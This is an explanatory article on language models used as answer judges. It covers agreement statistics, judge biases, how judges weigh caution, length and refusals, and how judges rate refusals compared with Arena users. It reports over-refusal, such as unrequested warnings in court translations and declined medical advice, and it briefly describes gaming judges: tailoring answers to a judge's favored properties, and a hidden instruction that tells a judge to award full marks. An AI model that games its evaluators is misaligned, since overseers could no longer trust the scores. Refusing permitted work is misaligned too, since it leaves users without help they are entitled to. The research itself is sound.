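# Where language models used as evaluators disagree with people: caution, refusal, uncertainty and length

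## How language models came to judge answers in place of people

Language models are programs that generate text, and most people know them as chatbots. Anyone who builds or buys one needs a way to tell how good its answers are. A short script can check a sum or a multiple-choice answer against an answer key, but many requests, such as a travel post about Hawaii or an explanation of inflation for a five-year-old, have no answer key. Researchers used to score such text by counting the words it shared with a reference text, which works poorly for open-ended answers, or by asking people to judge it, which is slow and expensive. Since 2023, they have increasingly used another language model as the judge.

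An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model that scores an answer or picks the better of two. Some of its verdicts are simply right or wrong, and accepting a false date is an error. Others concern value-laden axes, which are qualities that competent people may reasonably want more or less of, such as caution, admitted doubt, willingness to help rather than refuse, and length. A divergence is a systematic difference, as opposed to random error, between a judge's verdicts and those of a named group of people.

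### Pairs, scores and win rates

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better answer. In single-answer scoring, it reads one answer and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. The number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten models to 190 for twenty. Single-answer scoring avoids this growth, but *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) warned that scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. A judge can also be given a reference solution to compare answers against. This helped a good deal in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-4 passed wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials with a plain prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately.

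The instructions to a judge can be very short. A pairwise prompt might read:

> Here are a user's question and two answers, A and B. Which answer is better? Give a brief reason, then reply "A", "B" or "tie".

Zheng and colleagues' pairwise prompt is longer. It lists the factors to consider ("helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail") and includes instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants. It doesn't specify how much each factor should count, and it doesn't mention caution, refusals or admitted doubt, so the judge has to rely mostly on its training to assess those three.

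Prompts also differ in how they handle ties. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes versions with two, three and four options. With two, the judge must choose one answer. With three, it can also call a tie. With four, it can mark a tie as both good or both bad.

Ties matter because the usual summary of many comparisons is the win rate, the share that a model wins, and it depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model wins 40 comparisons out of 100, ties 30 and loses 30. Its win rate is 40% if ties count for nothing, 55% if each counts as half a win, and 57% if ties are excluded. Some reports instead add wins and ties together, which would give 70%. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional work, did this in a headline result, reporting that 47.6% of the documents and other work products from Claude Opus 4.1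 were as good as the human expert's or better.

### What the verdicts are for

Model judges are most visible in leaderboards, which are public rankings of models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) names AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard among the benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) that adopted model judges. Developers also use judges privately to choose between candidate versions of a model before release. Judges can help select individual answers too. In one GDPval experiment, OpenAI had its system attempt each task four times and used GPT-5 as the judge in choosing among the attempts.

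Judges also supply training data. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to train chatbots, people compare answers and the developer trains the model toward the kind they prefer. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes how AlpacaFarm, a 2023 project that simulated this process, replaced the people's verdicts with a judge's. More recent methods can do without comparisons. In *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026), a fixed judge scores each answer against a list of weighted criteria, and the score is the reward. A judge's bias matters more in training than on a leaderboard because it changes how the model behaves, not just where it ranks.

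A judge of the sort described so far is a general-purpose model that follows written instructions. A reward model is a model that developers have trained on preference data to give an answer a number, which then serves as the signal in training another model. The usual recipe rests on the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised for paired comparisons. If the reward model gives answer A the number a and answer B the number b, then

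P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

If the two numbers are equal, A has a 50% chance of winning. If A leads by one point, the chance is about 73%, and if it leads by two, about 88%. Training adjusts the numbers until these probabilities fit the choices in the data as well as possible. Changing a reward model's standards therefore usually takes new data and more training, whereas a developer can change a prompted judge's standards, at least in part, by rewriting the prompt.

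Reward models and prompted judges are no longer clearly distinct. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a generative reward model that writes out its assessment under a rubric, as a prompted judge would, but is first trained specially for the task. It was trained to match the median scores of several frontier models, so the preferences it learned came from other judges.

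### Where human verdicts come from

The largest public source of human verdicts is Chatbot Arena, a comparison site that began as a student project at UC Berkeley. It later became LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them. LMArena also let people call a tie or reject both answers. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site shows the models' names only after the vote, counts only votes cast blind, and uses them to rank the models with the Bradley-Terry formula. AI companies also test unreleased models there under codenames to help decide which version to release. The site had gathered about 30,000 votes after its first month in 2023. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, wrote in *$100M in eight months* that by the end of June 2026 it had passed 82 million votes and had more than 10 million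 visitors a month.

Anyone can vote on Arena, and voters bring their own questions. Companies that want more control pay raters to judge a set list of comparisons under written guidelines. For specialist work they turn to experts, who cost far more. The GDPval graders came from the occupations whose work they were judging, and each comparison took them over an hour on average. Even so, two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an automated grader that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, though they don't consider it a full substitute for people.

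### The MT-Bench study

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues ran the comparison that did most to establish language models as judges. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions covering writing, roleplay, mathematics, coding and four other areas, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged the same pairs.

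With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of the opening questions, while the raters agreed with each other on 81%. Chance agreement would have been 50%. With ties included, the figures were 66% for GPT-4 and 63% between raters, against 33% by chance. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, GPT-4's agreement with the raters was one point lower than their agreement with each other. A check against 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena gave a similar result. The researchers also showed raters GPT-4's reasoning when it disagreed with them. The raters found the reasoning reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own verdict in 34%.

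The practice spread because language models seemed to match people's judgments about as well as people matched each other's, at a small fraction of the cost, and their verdicts came with explanations. Norman and colleagues now point to hundreds of documented deployments in industry.

The 85% figure, however, covers only 859 of the 1,343 votes in that comparison, because the rest involved a tie or a GPT-4 verdict that changed when the answers swapped places. Many of those 859 votes were probably on easy pairs, because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chatbot. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for those far apart. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledged that they had largely neglected safety and had combined several aspects of helpfulness into one verdict. The study therefore offered good evidence that GPT-4 could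 tell a strong answer from a weak one, but very little about how it would judge a refusal.

They did look for several faults in their judges, including a taste for long answers. Two of these faults, position bias and self-preference, have nothing to do with values. Position bias is a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Given pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 reached the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. Among the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested in 2026, the preference for one position ranged from 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points away from an even split. Self-preference, as *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measures it, is a tendency to rate one's own answers more favorably than outside judges rate them, though *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that only 8 of 20 models favored their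 own answers, while 9 leaned against them.

Running each comparison in both orders removes much of the position bias, and a panel of judge models from different companies can reduce self-preference. A lean toward caution is harder to deal with than either of these biases, because some people share it and have good reasons to.

### Why raw agreement misleads

Percentages such as 85% sound high partly because readers compare them with zero. Two judges who never looked at the answers would still agree some of the time, and if both of them approved nearly everything they would agree nearly always. In 1960 Jacob Cohen proposed a correction, now known as Cohen's kappa:

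κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement, and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each side gives each verdict. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance.

If a judge and a human rater each approve about 82% of answers and their verdicts are unrelated, both will approve about 67% of the answers and both will reject about 3%, so they will agree on 70% by chance. If they actually agree on 80%, their agreement is 10 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 30. Kappa is the ratio of the two, (0.80 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70), or 0.33.

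Gaps of this size occur in practice. In *ContextAdapt* (2026), a test of how models adapt to context, two judge models agreed on 90.8% of verdicts about whether an outcome was correct, but kappa was only 0.45. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behavior in AI, a judge agreed with human annotators 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. (The annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76.) By the kappa formula, chance would have produced about 83% agreement in *ContextAdapt* but only about 54% in *EUDAIMONIA*, so the *EUDAIMONIA* result was better despite its lower percentage.

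Kappa also needs careful reading. Norman and colleagues report that their 21 judges agreed with people on 79% to 85% of MT-Bench comparisons, while kappa was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, can't account for all of it, because at the one-third chance rate they use, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Part of the gap probably reflects poor agreement between judges and people on ties, since the agreement figures leave out pairs that people called ties and the kappas appear to include them.

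Kappa, too, is a single number for a whole set of answers, so it doesn't show where the disagreements fall, which determines how they affect the results. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, compared various ways of marking trivia answers from nine models. One was a crude program that accepted any answer containing the reference phrase. It matched human markers rather poorly on individual answers but ranked the nine models almost exactly as people did, because its mistakes affected all the models in much the same way.

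A judge's overall agreement with people can hide mistakes that cluster on one kind of answer. In a set of 1,000 comparisons, 50 might set a refusal against an attempt to help. If a judge agrees with people on only 20% of those 50 and on 90% of the rest, its overall agreement is 86.5%, slightly higher than the GPT-4 result that launched the practice. A developer who looked only at that figure would not see that the judge reverses the human verdict in four out of five comparisons involving a refusal. Models that refuse often would rank too high or too low on a leaderboard, and a model trained on the judge's verdicts would learn to refuse more, or less, than people wanted.

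## Misreading an answer and weighing it differently

When a judge reverses the human verdict on refusals, it may have misread the answers, for instance by taking "I can't book that for you, but here is how to do it" for a flat refusal. Or it may have read them as people do but rated the refusal higher. A clearer definition of refusal could fix the misreading, but it wouldn't help if the judge already identifies refusals correctly.

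### What counts as a divergence

How long an answer should be is a value judgment, because a pharmacist checking a dose wants a single line where a student may want a page. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "subjectivity" for judgments like this that have no unique correct answer, such as whether a response is "appropriately cautious".

The simplest way to look for a divergence between a judge and a named group of people is to collect pairs in which one answer is plainly more cautious and count how often each picks it. In an invented example, a judge picks the cautious answer in 60% of the pairs and a group of nurses picks it in 45%, so the judge diverges from the nurses by 15 points toward caution. If a group of hospital lawyers picks it in 75%, the same judge diverges from them by 15 points away from caution, so the number can't be interpreted without naming the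 group.

Much of the disagreement between judges and people has causes other than weighing an answer differently. Sometimes the judge makes a factual error, which a reader can check in an encyclopedia. Sometimes the judge is noisy and gives a different verdict when someone reruns the same comparison. Noise averages out over many comparisons, but a divergence in how the judge weighs answers does not. A judge can also be tricked, for example by an instruction hidden in an answer to award full marks. Nobody wants an evaluator to follow such an instruction, so the disagreement isn't about values.

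A misreading is not always easy to tell from a difference in weighing. If a judge marks down advice on how to "kill" a frozen computer program because it takes the word literally, it will look too cautious, but it has misread the answer.

Counting verdicts can also be misleading because cautious answers tend to differ from bold ones in other ways. They may be longer, more formal or less specific, so a judge that appears to favor caution may only favor length. To tell the two apart, researchers need to estimate how much each quality affects the verdict while holding the others fixed.

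### From answer to verdict in two steps

Cao and colleagues divide a judge's work into two steps. Perception is the judge's reading of which answer has more of a given quality. Prioritization is how much each perceived quality counts in the overall verdict. One formula connects them:

P(A preferred) = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

A common shorthand for the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is σ(b + Σ w·d). Each d records what the judge perceives on one quality: +1 if A has more of it, −1 if B has more, and 0 if the judge finds no clear difference. Each w is an axis weight, which measures how strongly that quality moves the verdict. The weight is positive if more of the quality helps an answer and negative if it hurts. The constant b is a lean toward A that the measured qualities don't explain. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns the total into a probability,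 and a total above zero makes A the favorite. The Bradley-Terry formula uses the same curve, but applies it to the gap between two scores instead of a weighted sum of perceived differences.

Researchers infer these weights rather than reading them directly from the model. They collect many verdicts, along with readings of each quality, and find the weights that best predict the verdicts.

In an invented example, two judges read a pair of answers the same way but prefer different ones. Both find answer A more qualified (it has more conditions and caveats) and answer B more direct, so d is +1 for qualification and −1 for directness, and b is 0. The first judge has weights of 0.9 on qualification and 0.4 on directness. Its total is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, which gives A a 62% chance of being preferred. The second judge has weights of 0.3 and 0.8, so its total is 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and A's chance is 38%.

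Suppose a judge with weights of 0.9 and 0.4 fails to detect the caveats in A. Its d for qualification is 0 and its total is −0.4, so it gives A a 40% chance. That is almost the same as the 38% from the judge that detected the caveats but gave them less weight. Researchers can't distinguish the two cases from verdicts alone, so they also have to ask about the individual qualities.

Judges can also agree when their weights differ. If A is both more qualified and more direct, the two judges in the example give it 79% and 75%, although their weights are nearly opposite. Only pairs that force a trade-off reveal the weights. Something similar may explain a result in Machidon and Centa Strahovnik (2026). *Agreement Is Not Alignment* collected moral judgments on 500 items from people and language models, along with the reasons for each. The models often matched the human majority's verdict, but their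 reasons differed systematically from people's in how much they drew on harm, respect, promise-keeping, justice and other grounds. The reasons a model writes down may not be the ones that produced its verdict, so this is weaker evidence about weights than a pattern of choices would be. It is still a reason not to assume that models and people have the same priorities because they reach the same verdicts.

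### Human users and GPT-4-Turbo in 2024

*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to estimate weights for people and models side by side. Its models and results are long out of date, but its design shows well what fitted weights can and can't reveal.

The researchers took 5,240 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, each with a visitor's vote, and had 32 language models judge the same pairs. They defined 29 properties, such as friendliness, harmlessness and freedom from severe errors. They measured length by counting words and had GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the most advanced models, annotate the answers for the other properties. For each kind of question, they then estimated how much weight people and each model gave to each property. They reported each weight as the probability that an answer wins if it beats its rival on that property and ties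 on all the others, so 50% means the property makes no difference.

People disliked answers that "admit limits", a label that covers admissions of a mistake and statements such as "I can't access the internet", but not expressions of doubt in general. Li and colleagues reported the most and least favored properties for 16 groups of questions. Admitting limits was among the three least favored for people in 14 of those groups and for GPT-4-Turbo in only 4. People's dislike was especially strong in casual conversation and in response to unsafe requests, where they apparently wanted an answer anyway.

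The paper's summary says that advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo put more emphasis on harmlessness, but the results are less clear. For unsafe requests, harmlessness ranked near the bottom for people but not for GPT-4-Turbo. Across all 16 groups, though, it was in the bottom three in nine groups for people and six for GPT-4-Turbo. Most of the answers were harmless (the average rating was 2.90 out of 3), so few pairs gave people or the model a chance to show a preference.

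The clearest numerical gap concerned severe errors. All else equal, people preferred the answer with fewer of them 63% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo did so 76% of the time, which correspond to weights of roughly 0.5 and 1.2 in the formula. Li and colleagues describe people as less sensitive to errors, which fits the votes but doesn't show that people cared less about errors. A visitor who didn't know the subject may not have noticed an error, and because the fitting used GPT-4-Turbo's annotations for everyone, errors that people missed would lower the human weight. GPT-4-Turbo was judging errors it had identified itself.

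The human weights are even harder to interpret because Li and colleagues treated all the visitors as one judge. If half the visitors liked a quality and half disliked it, the fitted weight would be near zero, as if they were all indifferent. This may partly explain why GPT-4-Turbo's preferences generally came out stronger than the human ones.

Li and colleagues also tried to exploit the weights that judges give to different properties of an answer. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 questions with reference answers from GPT-4-Turbo. They instructed various models to write answers with the three properties that the judge favored most for each kind of question. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, these instructions raised GPT-4-Turbo's win rate from 50% to 81.94%.

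That figure is the largest in the experiment and comes from a weak judge. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, tailoring raised scores by at most 2.76 points, while answers written to have its three least-liked properties lowered one score by 27.92 points. When two of the researchers judged a sample of 80 questions themselves, tailoring raised scores by at most 3.75 points and the disliked properties lowered them by up to 20. The competent judges therefore penalized disliked properties more than they rewarded tailoring. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were ordinary, but someone could exploit them by writing answers to suit them.

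### Twenty-one judges and 87 qualities

Li and colleagues could not separate how a judge reads an answer from how it weighs what it reads, because nearly all their readings came from a single model. In *JudgeProfile*, published in September 2026, Cao and colleagues had every judge supply its own readings. They gathered 50,013 pairs of answers from 17 public datasets, including MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, and used 21 judge models from seven model families, none of them from OpenAI or Anthropic. The judges ranged from very small models to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

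Each judge first chose the better answer overall. In separate requests, it then chose which answer had more of each of 87 attributes, including humor, hedging, verbosity and refusal tendency. The researchers asked every attribute question twice, once with the answers in each order, and kept a reading only if it was the same both times. This took 182.7 million requests.

The judges agreed much more about the answers' attributes than about which answer was better. Two judges agreed on which answer had more of an attribute in 85.9% of the comparisons that counted when they picked opposite winners, and in 91.9% when they picked the same winner. Chance agreement would be about 50%. These averages exclude two small models that chose the answer presented second about 80% of the time. Including them lowers the figure for opposite winners to 83.6%.

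One pair of answers addressed a question about the best home workout. Answer A said that the choice depends on the person and recommended seeing a doctor and a trainer. Answer B listed exercises such as squats and chin-ups. All 21 judges found B more specific, and 20 found A more qualified (the remaining one gave no stable reading). The judges split 10 to 11 on which answer was better.

Cao and colleagues then looked for disagreement that differences in perception could not explain. They selected cases in which two judges had stable readings on at least 20 of the same attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose opposite winners in 14.5% of these cases, compared with 21.8% of cases in which their readings conflicted on at least one attribute.

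Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed between judges. The researchers fitted each judge's weights twice, on separate halves of the data, and the two sets matched closely, with a reliability between 0.911 and 0.986, where 1 is perfect. The correlation between judges averaged only 0.609. If all the judges had shared one set of weights, sampling error alone would have lowered it to about 0.94. Even two generations of Google's Gemma models differed. Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness. As expected from these differences, Cao and colleagues found that changing only the weights changes how well a judge matches people.

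### The same pattern among people

Seven human raters also judged 23 pairs, answering two or three attribute questions about each. Case 23 was a request to complete a rhyme that began "Off with your" and "Dance till your". Answer A contained a statement that the lines were unfamiliar, a request for more context, a couplet about a hat and flat feet, and a final caveat. Answer B was just a couplet. All seven raters found A more heavily qualified and B more direct, but two preferred A and five preferred B. Of the 21 models, 8 preferred A and 13 preferred B.

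Overall, the seven raters agreed with one another on 92.3% of attribute comparisons but on only 62.1% of winners. People therefore also disagree with one another about caution, and no evaluator could have matched all seven raters on the rhyme.

The same cases allow a direct comparison between people and models. On 54 of 55 attribute questions, the majority of people and the majority of models gave the same reading. (The exception was a tie among the people over which of two lists of hobbies was funnier.) On the overall winner, the two majorities matched in only 13 of 22 cases. A question about care after a tooth extraction is typical of the mismatches. One answer recommended flossing and keeping the mouth from drying out. The other declined to give medical advice and suggested a doctor or nurse. Nearly everyone, human or model, identified the refusal as the more safety-minded answer and the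 advice as the more specific one. Thirteen of the 21 models preferred the refusal, while people preferred the advice by four votes to two, with one abstention. (More specific does not mean medically sound, as Cao and colleagues point out.)

The models and the raters seem to have seen the same things in the answers and differed only in how they weighed them. But this is very little evidence. The researchers picked 21 of the 23 cases because the models disagreed about them, so the models' majority often depended on one or two votes and could easily have been reversed. The raters gave their overall verdict before they answered the attribute questions, so the verdict may have influenced those answers. The cases show that such divergences exist, but not how common they are.

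### How far the two steps can be separated

The 85.9% figure is an average over all 87 attributes, which differ from one another. The table below, from Cao and colleagues' results for all 21 judges, shows how well pairs of judges agreed on selected attributes when they picked opposite winners. The third column gives the share of those cases in which both judges had a stable reading. The last column gives the average size of the axis weight, where 1 is the average for all attributes.

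| Attribute | Agreement on who has more | Both readings stable | Size of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment of limitations | 92.9% | 12.7% | 1.0 |
| Verbosity | 92.5% | 44.4% | 0.8 |
| Harmfulness | 91.5% | 5.0% | 5.4 |
| Hedging | 89.4% | 18.0% | 0.6 |
| Safety conservatism | 87.2% | 10.5% | 1.1 |
| Refusal tendency | 86.5% | 6.9% | 1.7 |
| Strategy quality | 68.4% | 21.6% | 3.0 |
| Final-answer correctness | 66.0% | 9.9% | 3.9 |
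| Factual accuracy | 64.2% | 14.8% | 1.2 |
| Calibration | 62.4% | 11.0% | 1.9 |

Judges rarely differ about which answer is longer, hedges more or is more of a refusal, but they differ much more about which is right. One explanation is that checking a fact takes knowledge, while anyone can spot a caveat. The low figure for calibration fits this explanation. Calibration concerns whether an answer's confidence is warranted, and judges who agree that an answer hedges can still disagree about whether the hedge is justified.

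The two-step model works well for caution, refusal, uncertainty and length, where most of the disagreement between judges probably comes from the weights. It works less well for correctness, where the direction of cause is also unclear. Two judges agreed on final-answer correctness 91.9% of the time when they picked the same winner, but only 66.0% when they picked opposite winners. For verbosity, the two figures were nearly equal, at 93.5% and 92.5%. These data can't show whether the judges' views on correctness decided their verdicts, or whether judges that liked an answer for other reasons were more inclined to call it correct, as people often are. Unlike deciding which answer is longer, deciding which has the better strategy is already part of deciding which answer is better.

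The third column points to a more serious limitation. Across all attributes, when two judges (of the 19 without severe position bias) picked opposite winners, both had a stable reading in only 22% of cases. In the rest, at least one judge found no clear difference or changed its reading when the answers swapped places. When the researchers instead accepted every first reading, stable or not, the judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7% of the time, so agreement on attributes was no longer higher. The claim that judges perceive answers alike therefore holds for differences clear enough that the reading stays the same after a swap. For subtler differences, judges may well disagree both in how they read the answers and in how they weigh what they read.

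The 14.5% figure should be discounted similarly. Cao and colleagues asked for each overall verdict only once and in one order, so some of those opposite winners must be due to noise or position bias rather than a difference in priorities. Leaving out the two small models with severe position bias lowers the figure to about 12%. Raising the requirement from 20 shared attributes to 40 lowers it to 7.5%, though the pairs that pass the stricter test may also be easier to judge. A judge's reading also records only which answer has more of a quality, not how much more, so two judges might agree that A is more cautious while one finds the difference trivial and the other large.

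In another check, the researchers replaced either the readings or the weights in each judge's formula and measured how well the formula still predicted that judge's verdicts. It predicted 82.2% of them with the judge's own readings and weights, 79.9% with another model's weights, and 73.9% with different readings. This rules out the conclusion that perception hardly matters. But the researchers warn against concluding that perception matters more than prioritization, because changing the readings alters the data for every pair, while changing the weights alters a single list of 87 numbers.

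The weights describe a judge's behavior, but the study doesn't show that a model actually adds up qualities in this way. Many of the attributes also overlap. Verbosity, elaboration and level of detail tend to rise together, so the fitting procedure has to divide the credit among them somewhat arbitrarily, and the weight on any one of them is less reliable than the overall pattern. A single fixed weight also can't describe a judge that weighs caution heavily in a medical answer and hardly at all in a rhyme. Li and colleagues found that preferences varied greatly with the kind of question, for both people and GPT-4-Turbo.

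### Direction and strength

A study with a similar-sounding distinction appeared at a workshop of ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference. Chun (2026), in *Moral Orientation and Calibration*, had 40 judge models score 3,032 social-media comments from −5 (strongly harmful to a social group) to +5 (strongly supportive). The comments came from a dataset in which human annotators had already rated hate speech. Chun placed each comment on six moral axes, purity among them, and estimated how strongly each axis predicted the severity of the human ratings and of each judge's scores. This gave one list of six weights for people and one for each judge, separately for each of 50 target groups. Two measures compare the lists:

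Moral orientation fit = ½ × (1 + cos θ)

Calibration error = √( ⅙ × Σ (judge's weight − human weight)² )

Here θ is the angle between the two lists, treated as arrows in six dimensions. If a judge's weights are half the human weights on every axis, the arrows point the same way and the orientation fit is a perfect 1, but the calibration error is above zero because the judge reacts too weakly. Chun's idea is that a judge may react to the wrong concerns, or react to the right ones too strongly or too weakly, and that you can't tell which from a single agreement score.

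Both of the study's measures concern prioritization. They make a useful distinction between the balance among a judge's weights and the weights' overall size. Everyone's weights are based on the same placement of the comments, so the study doesn't test whether a judge perceives a comment as people do. In a simple choice between two answers, only the balance can change which answer the judge favors. Doubling both weights of the invented judge with 0.9 and 0.4, for example, raises answer A's chance from 62% to 73% but leaves A the favorite. Overall size matters more when the judge gives scores, as Chun's judges did, and when those scores are used as a training signal.

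Li and colleagues had seen a hint of this separation when they compared models before and after the training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot. In nine of ten cases the pattern of weights barely changed, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.96. But the models' preference for one answer over the other usually became much stronger.

Chun also suggests, as a hypothesis for further testing, that orientation and calibration vary together in human annotators but not in judge models. The evidence for this is weaker. Calibration error fell more steeply as orientation improved among people (a slope of −1.32) than among models (−0.27). But the models' points lay closer to their fitted line (an R² of 0.76, against 0.56 for people), which is hard to reconcile with a weaker relationship in the models. The two measures are also not independent. When two lists of weights point in different directions,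 calibration error rises too, and it rises faster if the weights are large. The steeper human slope could therefore mean only that individual annotators had larger weights.

The study's breakdown by target group doesn't depend on that claim. Thirteen of the 40 judges looked well aligned on their median result. Twelve of them had at least one target group where their calibration error was low but their weights pointed in a different direction from the human weights. Among the commercial models, these cases clustered in politics. The human weights come from the annotators of one English-language dataset, and Chun does not present them as a universal moral standard.

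## Refusals and cautious answers

A model can refuse or answer cautiously in several ways, and language models used as judges disagree with people much more about some of these than others. Suppose a tenant writes that the landlord has changed the locks and asks how to get back into the apartment. Five invented replies show the main ways a model might respond with a refusal or caution.

| Kind | Example |
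|---|---|
| Ethical refusal | "I can't help with getting past a lock, because that could be illegal." |
| Technical refusal | "I can't tell you, because I have no access to your city's housing rules." |
| Disclaimer | "I'm not a lawyer, but many locksmiths will open the door if you show them your lease." |
| Partial compliance | "There are several ways to regain entry, and the right one depends on the lock and on local rules." |
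| Cautious advice | "Don't touch the door. Call the housing office, ask for its lockout procedure and keep a record of every call." |

In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request on grounds of harm, law or morality, while in a technical refusal it declines because it lacks the ability or data. With a disclaimer, the model states a limit or a concern but still answers. In partial compliance, it gives general information and leaves out the specifics. Cautious advice is a complete answer that encourages the user to take the safer course.

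Clear refusals are easy to recognize. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on translating and summarizing violent and sexual passages from Swiss court rulings. Given one passage about child abuse, Llama 3.3 refused, Gemma 4 summarized it with a content warning, and Qwen3 summarized it without one. Three judge models labeled every output. They agreed almost perfectly on which outputs were refusals (a multi-rater kappa of about 0.98) and somewhat less on which carried disclaimers (0.75 to 0.80). Counting only refusals would have missed most of Gemma 4's caution, because it refused at most 0.2% of requests but attached disclaimers to 26.5% of its translations. An unrequested warning in a translation is a defect for a court clerk.

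Partial compliance is harder to classify, even for people. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), any two of the three human annotators agreed on about 90% to 95% of answers, and their disagreements were typically over partial compliance. Misreading is therefore seldom the reason a judge and a person disagree over a flat refusal, but it may well be the reason they disagree over a vague half-answer.

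The reason for a refusal can also be unclear. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful requests to 16 models. Of the replies that didn't comply, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited the model's own rules, 1% said the model was unable to comply, and 23% gave no reason. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its refusals. Anyone who labels "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that" as an ethical refusal has inferred the reason from the request.

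### Ethical refusals on Chatbot Arena

*AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) is the largest comparison of how users and model judges rate refusals. It uses 49,938 of 57,477 votes from Chatbot Arena, keeping only those cast after a single question. Pasch labeled the answers with a classifier from an earlier study of refusals, *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025). The classifier is a small language model trained on 3,500 hand-labeled answers, and its accuracy is 88%. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, two leading models of 2024, then judged the same pairs of answers using the MT-Bench prompt format. The table gives the percentage of wins, ties and losses for each kind of answer.

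| Kind of answer | Number | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36 / 31 / 33 | 46 / 9 / 44 | 50 / 3 / 47 |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38 / 28 / 34 | 46 / 8 / 46 | 49 / 2 / 49 |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30 / 31 / 39 | 43 / 9 / 48 | 44 / 3 / 53 |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8 / 41 / 51 | 31 / 19 / 50 | 27 / 15 / 58 |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16 / 39 / 46 | 27 / 14 / 59 | 24 / 9 / 66 |

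Ethical refusals won 8% of the time when users were the judges, 31% with GPT-4o and 27% with Llama. Pasch calls this gap "moderation bias", although ethical refusals still lost more often than they won with both models.

Comparing 8% with 31% also exaggerates the gap, because the judges called fewer ties than users did. On ordinary answers, GPT-4o called a tie 9% of the time and users 31%. Ethical refusals lost almost equally often with users (51%) and GPT-4o (50%), so nearly all of GPT-4o's extra wins correspond to ties among the users. When ties are excluded, ethical refusals won about 14% of comparisons with users, 38% with GPT-4o and 32% with Llama. For technical refusals the figures are 26%, 31% and 27%, so the gap remains for ethical refusals but mostly disappears for technical ones.

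Leaving out ties doesn't fully correct for a judge's tendency to avoid them, because many ties may come from pairs in which both models refused. Suppose that 40 of every 100 ethical refusals faced another refusal and that users called all those pairs ties. Now suppose a judge shares the users' preferences but avoids ties, and picks an arbitrary winner for 22 of those 40 refusals. Each such pair has one winner and one loser, so the judge adds 11 wins and 11 losses. Ethical refusals would then win 19%, tie 19% and lose 62% of comparisons. They would win 23% of decided comparisons, against 14% with users, so the judge would look more lenient even though it didn't favor refusals any more than users did. But GPT-4o picked ethical refusals 31% of the time. On these assumptions, avoiding ties accounts for about half of the 23-point gap in wins, and a real difference in preference accounts for the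 other half.

Length is another possible confounder, because refusals tend to be short and both users and judges favored longer answers. Pasch therefore fitted a linear regression to estimate how much each kind of answer changes the chance of winning or losing, holding fixed both answers' length and similarity to the question. The coefficients below are in percentage points, relative to an ordinary answer.

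| Effect on an answer's chances | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical refusal: winning | −32.2 | −11.5 | −23.2 |
| Ethical refusal: losing | +26.9 | +6.4 | +16.1 |
| Technical refusal: winning | −20.0 | −19.8 | −29.4 |
| Technical refusal: losing | +15.2 | +17.5 | +25.2 |

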